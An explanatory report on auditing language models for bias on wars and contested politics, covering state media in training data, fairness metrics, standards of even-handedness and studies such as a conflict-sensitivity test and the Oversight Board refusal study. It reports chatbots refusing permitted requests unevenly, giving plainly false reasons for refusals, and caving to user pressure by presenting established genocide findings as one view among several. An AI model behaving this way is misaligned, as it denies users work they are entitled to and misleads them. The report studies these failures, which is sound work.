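# Auditing Language Models for Bias and Fairness on Political and War-Related Subjects

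## What these audits examine

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek run on language models, and people ask them about wars much as they once asked search engines. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, reports that journalists, humanitarian workers, governments and ordinary citizens rely on model output in societies at war, and finds no established practice for checking whether that output makes the conflict worse.

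In this report, an audit is a planned test of a model's outputs that lets an outsider judge how the model behaves. These audits deal with contested subjects, meaning political matters on which the parties dispute the facts, the names, the law or the blame, such as who started a war or what to call a strip of land. The auditor wants to know whether the model treats the parties fairly. This is hard to establish, since two sides may look unequal in an answer either because the model favours one of them or because different things happened to them.

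### How a model comes to describe a war

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text but is poor at conversation. In post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. They also impose rules, some their own and some required by law, about what the model should refuse and how it should handle sensitive subjects. When web search is on, the system also fetches pages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Any of these steps can introduce a difference in how the parties are treated.

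Audits can examine the text used to train models. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large public collections of training text for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, and found 118 million articles. These make up well under one per cent of the pages in English, but far more in some smaller languages, such as Uyghur (17.8 per cent) and Belarusian (7.8 per cent). The wording reflects who owns the outlet. One Russian outlet writes in English that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one writes that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". In the English articles that Li and colleagues compared, the Russian ones outnumber the Ukrainian by about fifty to one.

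State media can appear in a model's training text without influencing its answers, so Waight, Yang and colleagues tested for influence directly in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They continued the pre-training of Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons when the question was in Chinese.

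Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, attribute most of the bias to post-training instead. They compared seven base models with the chatbots their developers had made from them. Each model read short invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft after it strayed over the border, and had to pick the country that acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no measurable lean towards or against China, while the chatbot version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the answers in the direction the developer's home region would suggest, though with only seven families this could be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The models were also small. Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may have leanings that a multiple-choice question doesn't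 reveal, and the Llama experiment shows that pre-training text can shift answers by itself, so it is still unclear how much each stage contributes.

Rules about what a model may say often show up as refusals to answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan and DeepSeek refused 60 per cent and about 36 per cent of the time, respectively, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. Chinese regulations require such services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism. The gap between Chinese and other models narrowed on less sensitive topics, which is consistent with the regulations causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot establish the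 cause. Companies outside China also write their own rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

Some audits examine web search. Li and colleagues gave four models articles from state media and asked which country a disputed territory belongs to. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media supplied the articles, and shifted most when the articles were in English and written for foreign readers. Those models were old by 2026, so the size of the effect today is uncertain, but chatbots still cite state media. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined how four popular chatbots surface Russian state media, and *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported similar citations in July 2026.

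An outsider usually sees only the finished answer, so an audit can show that a difference exists without showing which stage produced it. A result with web search on is also weak evidence of how the same model behaves with search off.

### Four uses

Audits on these subjects test four uses of a model. The examples that follow are invented.

*Answering questions.* A student might ask a chatbot why Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war in 2020 and get three paragraphs on one government's grievances and one sentence on the other's. Greene and Shapiro study this use in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, asking how often chatbot replies spread the narratives of state-backed influence campaigns. They fault earlier attempts for using few questions and not explaining how the questions were chosen.

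Some audits examine how a model summarises documents. For example, an aid worker might ask for a one-page summary of a forty-page report on the war in Sudan. The report describes killings by the army and by its paramilitary opponent, the Rapid Support Forces, but the summary could include only the killings by one of them. Because the auditor has the source document, they can check what the summary left out.

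Some audits examine the text or characters a model generates. Suppose a novelist asks for two soldiers, one Indian and one Pakistani, who meet at the line that divides Kashmir. The model might give one a family, some doubts and a sense of humour, and the other only a rifle. This portrayal can be biased even if no sentence is false, and there is no source document to check either character against.

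Some audits examine how models label conflict events. For example, a research group might use a model to classify news reports from Myanmar, and the model might label clashes started by the army as battles but similar clashes started by a rebel militia as attacks on civilians. In a test on reports from Nigeria and Cameroon, *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) found that Gemma, a Google model, labelled up to 18 per cent of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake.

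### Disparity, bias and legitimate difference

Suppose a model summarises a border war and gives nine sentences to one country's dead and one to the other's. This is a disparity, which is any measured difference in how a model treats two parties, whether or not it is judged unfair. More specifically, it is unequal visibility, a disparity in how often, how fully or in what role the parties appear.

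If an audit states that space should follow the number of deaths, and 900 people died on one side and 100 on the other, the nine-to-one split is a legitimate difference. If 500 had died on each side, the same split would be bias, which means a disparity that the audit's stated standard does not justify. Bias in this sense depends on the standard, so an auditor who held that each country deserves equal space would call the split biased even with 900 dead against 100.

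Much research on fairness does not distinguish disparity from bias. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward ignoring differences between groups. They object that some differences are real. The military draft in the United States applies only to men, so a model that answers as if it also applied to women is wrong.

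Models seem to treat groups identically by default. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models do this because it is the easier judgement, so they had the model decide whether the difference between the groups mattered before it answered. This beat the other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. On war-related subjects, the same habit produces false balance. Kryshtal found that five of nine model configurations failed at least 80 per cent of the time when users pressed for "balance" in cases where international courts had already assigned responsibility. An audit that rewarded only symmetry would have given those answers the highest score.

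### Portrayal and decisions

Unfair treatment can do harm in two ways. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the term representational harm when a text portrays someone in a negative, stereotypical or otherwise unfair way because of their identity, and allocational harm when resources, opportunities or services are distributed inequitably. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) lists erasure, the omission or invisibility of a group's language and experiences, among the representational harms.

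How a model portrays people can affect decisions about them. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied how model-written stories treat characters of different national origins. Minoritised nationalities appeared in subordinate roles more than fifty times as often as in dominant ones. The researchers are concerned partly about a US Department of Homeland Security pilot programme in which immigration officers practise interviewing refugees played by a model. Stereotyping the simulated refugee is already a harm of portrayal, and it leads to a harm of decision if an officer who trained on that stereotype then turns away a real applicant with a good case.

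Showing that biased portrayal leads to unequal decisions takes separate evidence. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) examined ten models on two tasks in which people compete for something scarce, and found that the usual measures of bias did not reliably reveal which groups lost out. When places are few, the outcome depends on who ranks at the top, and a gap between group averages can miss that. If an audit finds that a model casts one country's refugees in humbler roles, that is evidence of how the model portrays them, but it does not yet show who will get asylum.

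### Comparing groups and changing one identity

Fairness measures fall into two main types. One compares groups across many cases. The other tests whether changing only the identity in a single case changes the output.

The simplest group measure is the statistical parity difference: the rate at which a label goes to one group minus the rate for the other. Say a model labels 100 events involving an army and 100 involving a rebel force, and marks 30 of the army's and 45 of the rebels' as attacks on civilians. The difference is 30 minus 45, or −15 percentage points. Two quite different situations could lie behind that number:

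- The rebels really did attack civilians in 45 events and the army in 30, and the model got every label right.
- Both attacked civilians in 30 events. The model found all of these but also marked 15 of the rebels' 70 battles as attacks on civilians.

Equalised odds, a stricter measure, distinguishes these situations. It requires the true positive rate (the share of real attacks on civilians that the model marks as such) and the false positive rate (the share of other events that it wrongly marks as attacks on civilians) to be the same for both groups. The model meets this requirement in the first situation but not in the second, where its false positive rate is 21 per cent for the rebels and zero for the army. To apply the measure, the auditor needs to know what really happened in each event, and must get this from an event record, a dataset of violent events that people compile independently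 of the model.

The other family comes from counterfactual fairness, the idea that the output for a person should stay the same if that person had belonged to a different group. In hiring, auditors test this by sending the same CV under different names. The equivalent here is the identity swap, a pair of prompts that are identical except that the named parties change places. Bladon and Bent's border incidents work this way. Since the incident is invented and both countries take both roles, what one country did in it cannot explain a difference in the answers. Such pairs can still mislead, because the countries' names also evoke their real histories.

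### Why hiring and lending are poor guides

Both families were developed for narrow decisions, such as whether a bank should approve a loan. The application has fixed fields, the answer is yes or no, and within a few years the bank knows who repaid. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that technical definitions of fairness no longer apply well once a model serves every purpose and every population. One of its examples is the practice of withholding the sensitive attribute. A bank can remove gender from its form, but a question about a war makes no sense without the countries involved.

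There is also no single correct output. Two accurate summaries of the same battle can differ in what they put first, and a refusal is also an outcome because it affects who gets information. Results can also depend on the form of the request. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, gave one model four kinds of prompt and counted stereotyped words about Christian and Muslim men and women. Every group was above a 5 per cent warning line when the model continued stories, but none was when it wrote office memos, so an auditor who tested only one of these tasks could honestly have reached either verdict, depending on the task.

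The parties are different, too. A loan applicant is a person with a claim to equal treatment. A state or an armed group has no obvious claim to as much favourable text as its enemy, although the people who live under it have a claim not to be treated with contempt for where they were born. An audit that counts criticism of a government as hostility to its citizens will find bias where there may be none. An auditor can change an applicant's surname and still have recognisably the same applicant, but can't easily do the same with a state, because Russia with Ukraine's borders, army and past would no longer be Russia.

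Audits also examine how models treat disputed facts. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine. In one pair, Russia's 2022 invasion is explained mainly by concern for its security or mainly by ambition to dominate Ukraine. The study labels each statement by the side it favours, and expressly not by whether it is true. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the test can show only which way a model leans, not whether the lean is a mistake. In disputes where a court has ruled, or where both sides broadly accept a count of the dead, an auditor can test for accuracy as well as balance.

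## Choosing what counts as equal treatment

Whether an answer counts as biased depends on the audit's standard, so the auditor should choose one before reading the answers. An auditor who chooses afterwards can easily pick whichever standard gives the expected verdict. Most auditors want even-handedness, which means applying the same standards of accuracy, charity, help and scrutiny to opposing parties. Auditors who share this aim still disagree about particular answers because they disagree about what should stay the same from one party to the other.

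### Six possible standards

The most intuitive standard is identical treatment of identical acts. If two armies each shell a market, the model should describe, name and condemn the shelling in the same way. This standard works best when the auditor invents an event and swaps the identities of the two sides. *Poli-Bias* (2026), for instance, has models judge a fictional bombing in which Ukraine kills 106 Russian civilians, and the same bombing with the countries exchanged. Real wars rarely supply two identical acts. One market may have had soldiers in it, or one army may have warned people to leave, so the auditor has to decide which differences matter.

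Equal space for each side is easier to check because it only requires counting. It suits questions that have no settled answer, such as who should govern Kashmir. It fails when one side denies something that happened. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica, and two international courts have ruled that this was genocide. A summary that gave half its length to people who deny the genocide would still meet the standard. The auditor also has to know how many sides there are, which is disputed in Syria and eastern Congo.

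An auditor can instead ask that each view get space in proportion to the evidence or expert agreement behind it. If nearly every investigator concludes that one army fired a missile, most of the answer should cover that conclusion, with a sentence or two on the army's denial. This standard handles the Srebrenica case and works well for factual questions that many people have studied. But evidence is often unequal for bad reasons, as when a government keeps out journalists and investigators and so leaves less evidence of what its soldiers did. Kryshtal lists a related fault, giving too much weight to whichever actors have left more English text online. Agreement on the facts also doesn't settle who deserves the blame.

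When the user supplies a document, the natural standard is fidelity, meaning that the answer should convey what the document says and add nothing. The auditor can apply this standard without an opinion about the war. In *Anthropic’s Claude AI confesses it’s been trained to protect Israel*, Cook (2026) describes a former Australian diplomat who asked Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, to summarise a UN rapporteur's report on media coverage of Gaza. By Cook's account, Claude attacked the rapporteur's character instead. This is one anecdote from a hostile commentator, but if it happened as told, the answer failed the standard whatever the merits of the report. The standard works poorly when the source is unreliable. A faithful summary of an army's press release repeats any falsehoods in it, and a model that flagged them would score lower.

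Equal treatment can mean applying the same legal rule to both sides, even if the verdicts differ. For example, an auditor might check that the model applies the ban on deliberately attacking civilians to both armies and demands the same proof for each. This approach works best when a court or an official inquiry has already established the facts, but courts take years and many states don't accept their jurisdiction. The auditor also has to choose which rule to test. International law separates a state's right to go to war from how it fights, so an army defending its own country can still commit war crimes. Unless the auditor specifies the rule, the same answers from a model could be judged either fair or biased.

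Conflict sensitivity comes from aid work. Mary Anderson's book *Do No Harm* (1999) documented how well-meant aid had made conflicts worse, from Rwanda to Sri Lanka. Aid agencies responded with a principle that before acting in a fragile society, they should ask whether the action strengthens what divides its groups or weakens what connects them. According to Kryshtal, the UN, the OECD and more than 35 humanitarian organisations have adopted it as an operating standard. An auditor applying it to a language model judges an answer by its effects on people who have to live alongside each other, rather than by how it treats the parties. This catches faults that the other standards miss. For example, if an aid worker's notes call the Rohingya of Myanmar "kalar", which is a slur, a summary that kept the word would be faithful to its source and still do harm. The drawback is that true statements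 can also divide people. An accurate list of the villagers who took part in a massacre may provoke another, so the standard can lead a model to withhold true information. Auditors also can't see an answer's effects on a society by reading transcripts.

### A test of conflict sensitivity

Kryshtal turned this last standard into a test in 2026. Claude Opus 4 wrote 15 scenarios from a description of eleven patterns of harmful answers, including treating denial of atrocities as a legitimate view, failing to recognise ethnic slurs, and explaining a war by "ancient hatreds". The scenarios were set in places such as eastern Congo, South Sudan and post-conflict Belfast, and a peacebuilding practitioner checked that they were realistic. Each scenario also had five variants, in which the user pressed for balance, claimed professional authority or used coded language, or the scene moved to another region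 or another period. Kryshtal ran the resulting 90 three-turn conversations on each of six models from four companies, and ran three of the models both with and without extra reasoning, for nine configurations in total.

A judge model, which is a language model that scores the audited model's answers, rated each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a failure. In a conversation with such a score, the audited model might present genocide denial as a valid side of a debate.

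GPT-5.4-mini, from OpenAI, failed least, at 6 per cent, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed most, at 47 per cent. The kind of conversation mattered as much as the model. With coded language and slurs, the best models never failed, while Grok 4 failed 60 per cent of the time. Pressure for balance raised failure rates the most. Grok 4's rate rose from 20 per cent in the original scenarios to 87 per cent, and the older GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13 to 100 per cent. In one conversation, a user said that Serbian partners found the word "genocide" prejudicial in the title of a summary about Srebrenica. Grok 4 removed the word and moved the courts' finding to a later section, where it presented the finding as one interpretation among several.

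Scenarios about the most heavily reported wars, Israel–Palestine and Russia–Ukraine, had the highest average scores for insensitivity, while those about Rwanda and its neighbours were among the best handled. Kryshtal suggests that training data about older wars comes mostly from tribunal records and scholarship, and data about current wars mostly from partisan news, but did not test this.

A change as large as a rise from 13 to 100 per cent is unlikely to be noise, even though each percentage appears to rest on only 15 conversations. The judge is a bigger worry because it was Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the models tested, and the only configuration that did as well under pressure as on the original scenarios was Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking. Five runs of the judge on the same transcripts agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but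 that shows only that the judge was consistent. Two peacebuilding practitioners did score a sample blind to calibrate the scale. All the conversations were in English, which limits a test that depends on recognising local slurs.

### False balance and who decides

The failures under pressure are cases of false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparable when law or strong evidence has already established who was responsible. False balance is the main objection to giving each side equal space.

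The usual reply is that somebody has to declare the matter settled, and if the auditor does, the audit measures how far the model agrees with the auditor. Kryshtal's own examples support this objection. Kryshtal treats genocide as established both at Srebrenica and against the Rohingya. For Srebrenica, Kryshtal can cite judgments of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal and the International Court of Justice. For the Rohingya, Kryshtal relies on the US State Department and a UN fact-finding mission, and the case at the International Court of Justice is still open. Someone who thinks that only a court can settle such a question would mark some of the model's answers differently, but could still fault the model for letting a slur pass.

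An auditor can limit the problem by stating in advance whose findings will count as settled, for example final judgments of the International Court of Justice up to a given date, and reporting the settled and unsettled questions separately. The choice of authority is still political, since several governments at war reject that court. But a reader who also rejects it can set aside the results on settled questions and use the rest.

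### Counting a failure to distinguish as an error

Wang and colleagues built a test of their own that counts ignoring a real difference as a mistake. They call a model difference-aware if it treats groups differently where the groups really do differ, and measure this with eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the difference matters and in half it doesn't. Every question offers one group, the other group, or no difference. For the half where the difference matters, the score is

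DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

where A is the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong one, and C the number of times it answers that there is no difference. Guessing gives one third, and a model that always sees no difference gets zero. A second measure, contextual awareness, uses the other half of the questions to penalise a model that sees differences everywhere.

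Their questions are about religion, sex, race and occupation, mostly in the United States, but the method can also be applied to wars. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 questions asking which of two armies carried out a particular massacre, according to a UN inquiry. The model names the right army 600 times, names the wrong army 100 times, and answers "both equally" 300 times. Its DiffAware score is 0.6. The auditor can count the 300 "both equally" answers as false balance, and should report them separately from the 100 wrong-army answers. DiffAware penalizes both equally, but blurring responsibility is a different fault from blaming the wrong army.

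Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact from questions of value. An auditor can look up, at least roughly, which army killed more civilians in 2023. To judge which army behaved worse, the auditor must first define what makes conduct worse, and a critic can dispute that definition. More than half of the 37 earlier tests they reviewed fit neither category, because they never specified whether the model's output should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. A test that asks a model for a story about a soldier from each country has the same defect unless the auditor specifies this.

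### The condemnation test of August 2024

Egyptian Streets' *Why Do ChatGPT and Gemini Refuse to Condemn Israel?* (2024) describes a small test that asked both chatbots for an article condemning Russia's policies in its war on Ukraine, and then for the same about Israel and its war on Gaza. Both condemned Russia. On Gaza, ChatGPT called the conflict contentious and attributed the criticism to "critics of Israel's policies", while Gemini refused and suggested a Google search. ChatGPT would therefore meet a standard that only requires an answer to both requests, but not one that also requires the same tone. Gemini would meet neither.

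| Standard | Is the difference bias? | What the auditor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Identical treatment of identical acts | Yes, if the acts were alike | Which Russian acts the article condemned, and whether Israel did the same in similar circumstances |
| Equal space | The article on Russia is the faulty one | Only the two texts |
| Proportion to evidence | Yes, if the case against each was about equally strong | What courts, inquiries and experts had concluded by August 2024 |
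| Fidelity to sources | No verdict | Nothing, since the user supplied no document |
| One legal rule | Depends on the rule | Who attacked whom, or how each army treated civilians |
| Conflict sensitivity | Unclear | Who would read the article, and whether responsibility was already established |

The choice of legal rule makes the largest difference. The ban on aggressive war gave grounds for treating Russia and Israel differently. The UN General Assembly had deplored Russia's aggression in March 2022 by 141 votes to 5, whereas Israel said it was acting in self-defence after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, though the scope of that claim was disputed. The rules that protect civilians bind an army regardless of who started the war, so a model that condemned Russian strikes on hospitals should have applied the same test to Israeli ones. Egyptian Streets quotes only a few phrases, which are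 not enough to tell which of Russia's policies ChatGPT was referring to.

ChatGPT's answer to whether the war was a genocide is harder to defend. It called the topic contentious and left out the case before the International Court of Justice. In January 2024 the court had ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts, without deciding whether any had taken place. That order was the most relevant public fact, and both sides had reason to want it in the answer.

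The user made the same request about each war and got what they asked for only once. This complaint can be judged without facts about either war. Even-handedness includes giving equal help, and neither chatbot did so. But Gemini reportedly refused every prompt about Israel or Palestine, which looks more like a block on the whole subject than favouritism towards one side. A request to condemn Hamas would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

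Egyptian Streets does not mention any repeated trials, and with chatbots of that period the result from a single pair could be due to chance. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examined how Bard, Bing Chat and ChatGPT described Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. ChatGPT added a moral judgement to 40 to 50 per cent of its answers, and to only about half even when the prompts were on the same topic.

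Newer models have since replaced the ones involved. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the same pair on current models, but there are signs that the answers have changed. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, quotes a later ChatGPT answer that calls the evidence of genocide in Gaza strong and growing, and adds that no court has yet ruled conclusively. The Free Beacon objects to such answers as hostile to Israel. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, had already reached a similar verdict with a much larger test. The Algemeiner's *AI Language Models Promote Antisemitism and Anti-Israel Bias, ADL Warns* (2025) reports that the ADL collected 34,400 responses in six categories, two of which were bias against Israel and the war in Gaza. Models may have changed between August 2024 and March 2025, but the Egyptian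 Streets and ADL tests also used different definitions of a fair answer. Egyptian Streets wanted Israel condemned as Russia was, and treated a neutral tone as a failure.

### Do chatbots spare authoritarian leaders?

In July 2026, Euronews ran the headline *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). It was based on *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board's first study of language models. The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's decisions about what people may post. The study's findings are narrower than the headline.

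In March 2026 the Board put seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two of the requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The targets were leaders, offices, institutions and governments in ten places. Five of these enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board ran each prompt five times and collected 13,524 answers. The models refused 34 per cent of the requests for critical material about the first group and 14 per cent of those about the second.

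This large gap doesn't separate Western from non-Western governments, since Japan and Taiwan are in the permissive group. It also varies by chatbot. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests for either group and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 per cent for permissive governments and 59 per cent for restrictive ones. When users asked for an opinion instead, the models declined 41 per cent of the time for both groups. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive one. The models were also more likely to advise against joining protests in restrictive places, but often because of the danger to the protester. So some chatbots are less willing to write criticism of authoritarian leaders on request, but this doesn't mean they favour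 those leaders.

The refusals are bias by the standard of identical treatment, because the requests differ only in the target. A developer could answer that the difference is legitimate, since carrying a flyer against the King of Thailand can lead to prison there, unlike carrying one against King Charles in Britain. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits that explanation. The Board, which judges by international human rights law, objects that it sent its requests from Australia, so the refusals extend Thai or Saudi law to people it doesn't bind. But the flyer prompt mentions a protest in the country concerned, and none of the prompts indicates that the user is in Australia. Repeating the test with the user's location stated would show how much of the gap is due to the risk to the user.

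The danger to protesters cannot explain the whole pattern of refusals. Taiwan has strong protections for speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, mainly because of Anthropic's models. The reasons models gave were sometimes plainly false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make four of five flyers against President Erdoğan of Turkey, at one point citing a rule against targeting any political figure in any country, yet it made all five against President Trump. The Board doesn't claim to know what causes the pattern. None of its prompts was about a war, so the study is weak evidence of how a model would describe a war that these governments were fighting.

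### How companies and the US government define neutrality

Several developers now publish their own definitions of fair political treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) defines it as equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis for opposing viewpoints. The evaluation sends models paired prompts on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,350 pairs for even-handedness and recorded whether the answers acknowledged the other side and whether the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness at 97 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, and Llama 4 scored lowest at 66.

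Anthropic states that it looked mainly at current US politics and did not assess international contexts. Adding foreign topics would not fix this, because each prompt pair contains two opinions on one issue, while an audit of wars has to compare how the model treats two parties. "Condemn Russia's war" and "defend Russia's war" would make a pair in this design, but "condemn Russia's war" and "condemn Israel's war" would not, so the audit would miss the disparity of August 2024. To score high on the first pair, the model would also have to argue equally well for and against the invasion. Kryshtal therefore objects that the framework suits everyday politics but not conflicts in which international law has assigned responsibility. Anthropic's guidelines call for multiple perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, which leaves open who decides where consensus exists.

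An audit's results also depend on how the grader treats evasive answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5, used as an additional grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. ChatGPT's article on Gaza was this kind of answer.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores each answer separately. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and refusing without a valid reason. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from angry liberal to angry conservative. OpenAI found about 30 per cent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. It also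 estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence about answers on wars.

The topics come largely from US party platforms and cultural disputes, though OpenAI reports early signs that the same five faults appear in other regions. Scoring answers one at a time works poorly for wars, because two answers can each look acceptable and still hold two countries to different standards. One-sided coverage counts as a fault only if the user did not ask for one side, so ChatGPT's condemnation of Russia would not count, but Gemini's refusal on Gaza could still lose marks. OpenAI also left out web search, which can bring state media into the answers.

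The US government's definition applies to the models it buys. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The first principle would work quite well for wars, and is close to the standard of giving each account space in proportion to the evidence for it. The second would help little. The order's examples concern race and sex, and a preference for one country's account of a war need not be partisan or ideological in that sense. The second principle also does not cover unintended bias, such as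 a slant learned from state media in the training text.

The procurement guidance that followed in December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), mostly requires documentation. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics, but the guidance sets no passing score. They may also ask what a developer changed to comply with a foreign government's rules, which is more useful for audits of how models cover wars. The requirements do not bind national security systems, where much of the government's analysis of wars probably takes place, though the guidance encourages agencies to apply them there.

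In May, the Department of Energy (2026) applied the requirements to all its new orders of language models. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has since proposed a standard contract clause, with comments due by 3 August 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* that the clause would require contractors to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" according to the two principles. EPIC, an American privacy group, and its partners object that the government has never defined ideological neutrality. Under the draft they criticise, officials could test models against their own benchmarks and end a company's contract if its model failed.

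## Separating unequal visibility from real differences between events

An auditor who finds a gap in how a model covers two sides still has to work out what caused it. The easiest thing to measure is how often the model mentions each side's dead. Unequal counts may only reflect unequal losses, as in a border war with 900 dead on one side and 100 on the other, and the gap in mentions may even be smaller than the gap in losses. Equal counts don't prove fairness either, since a model could give one sentence to a massacre and one to a death from a stray bullet. The auditor therefore has to know what happened to each side before interpreting the counts.

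### A worked example

In a hypothetical war between sides P and Q, the civilians of each side suffer 100 attacks. Eighty of the attacks on P's civilians cause mass casualties, but only 20 of the attacks on Q's do. An auditor asks a model for a long history of the war and checks which of the 200 attacks appear in it.

| | Attacks on P | Mentioned | Attacks on Q | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
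| Minor | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 38 (38%) |

The overall gap of 4 percentage points, which is a statistical parity difference, suggests that the model slightly favours P. But at each level of severity, the model mentions attacks on Q more often, by 20 points. The overall rate is higher for P only because most attacks on P were severe and the model mentions severe attacks more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

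To separate the effect of severity from the effect of identity, the auditor works out how often the model would mention attacks on Q if they had been as severe as the attacks on P. That means keeping Q's mention rates and using P's mix of attacks:

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 per cent

The model mentions 42 per cent of the attacks on P, so the victims' identity contributes 42 − 62 = −20 points. Severity contributes 62 − 38 = +24 points, and together they give the 4-point difference in the table. Demographers use the same method, called standardisation, to compare death rates in an old population and a young one.

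Suppose a second model mentions 50 per cent of mass-casualty attacks and 10 per cent of minor ones, whoever the victims are. It would then mention 42 per cent of the attacks on P but only 18 per cent of those on Q (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10). This 24-point gap is larger than the first model's, even though the second model treats the two sides identically. An auditor who looked only at the overall rates would pass the first model and fail the second.

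In practice, the split can depend on whether the auditor applies P's mix of attacks to both sides or Q's. It does not here, because the model favours Q by 20 points at both levels of severity. If the model had mentioned only 10 per cent of the minor attacks on Q, identity would contribute −16 points with P's mix and −4 with Q's, and the auditor should report both. The sample also limits the finding. Only 20 attacks on Q caused mass casualties, and if each attack counts as an independent case, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the −20 runs from about −39 to −1, so 200 attacks are barely enough to show that the first model is unfair.

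### Direct, indirect and spurious paths

Attacks differ in more than severity. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gives a general method for splitting a disparity into its causes. It sorts the variables into four kinds, which in a war audit might be:

- X, the group: the side whose civilians came under attack.
- Z, background factors that go along with the group but are not effects of it, such as the month of the attack.
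- W, mediators, through which the group affects the outcome, such as the number of dead.
- Y, the outcome: whether the model mentions the attack.

The victims' group can directly affect how often the model mentions an attack, as when it mentions an attack less because the victims belonged to group P. The effect can also be indirect. If P's enemy has bombers and group Q's has only mortars, attacks on P kill more people, and the model mentions them more for that reason. Background factors can also create a spurious link between group and mentions. For example, most attacks on Q may have happened in the first month of the war, when international attention was greatest, and the model may mention events from that month more often.

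For two groups x₀ and x₁, Plečko writes the total disparity TV, which is the outcome rate for x₁ minus the rate for x₀, as

TV = DE − IE − SE

where DE is the direct effect, IE the indirect effect and SE the spurious effect. The minus signs are there because Plečko measures the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction, from x₁ back to x₀. With P as x₀ and Q as x₁, the example gives TV = 38 − 42 = −4. The direct effect is 62 − 42 = 20, the indirect effect is 62 − 38 = 24, and the spurious effect is zero because the example has no background factors.

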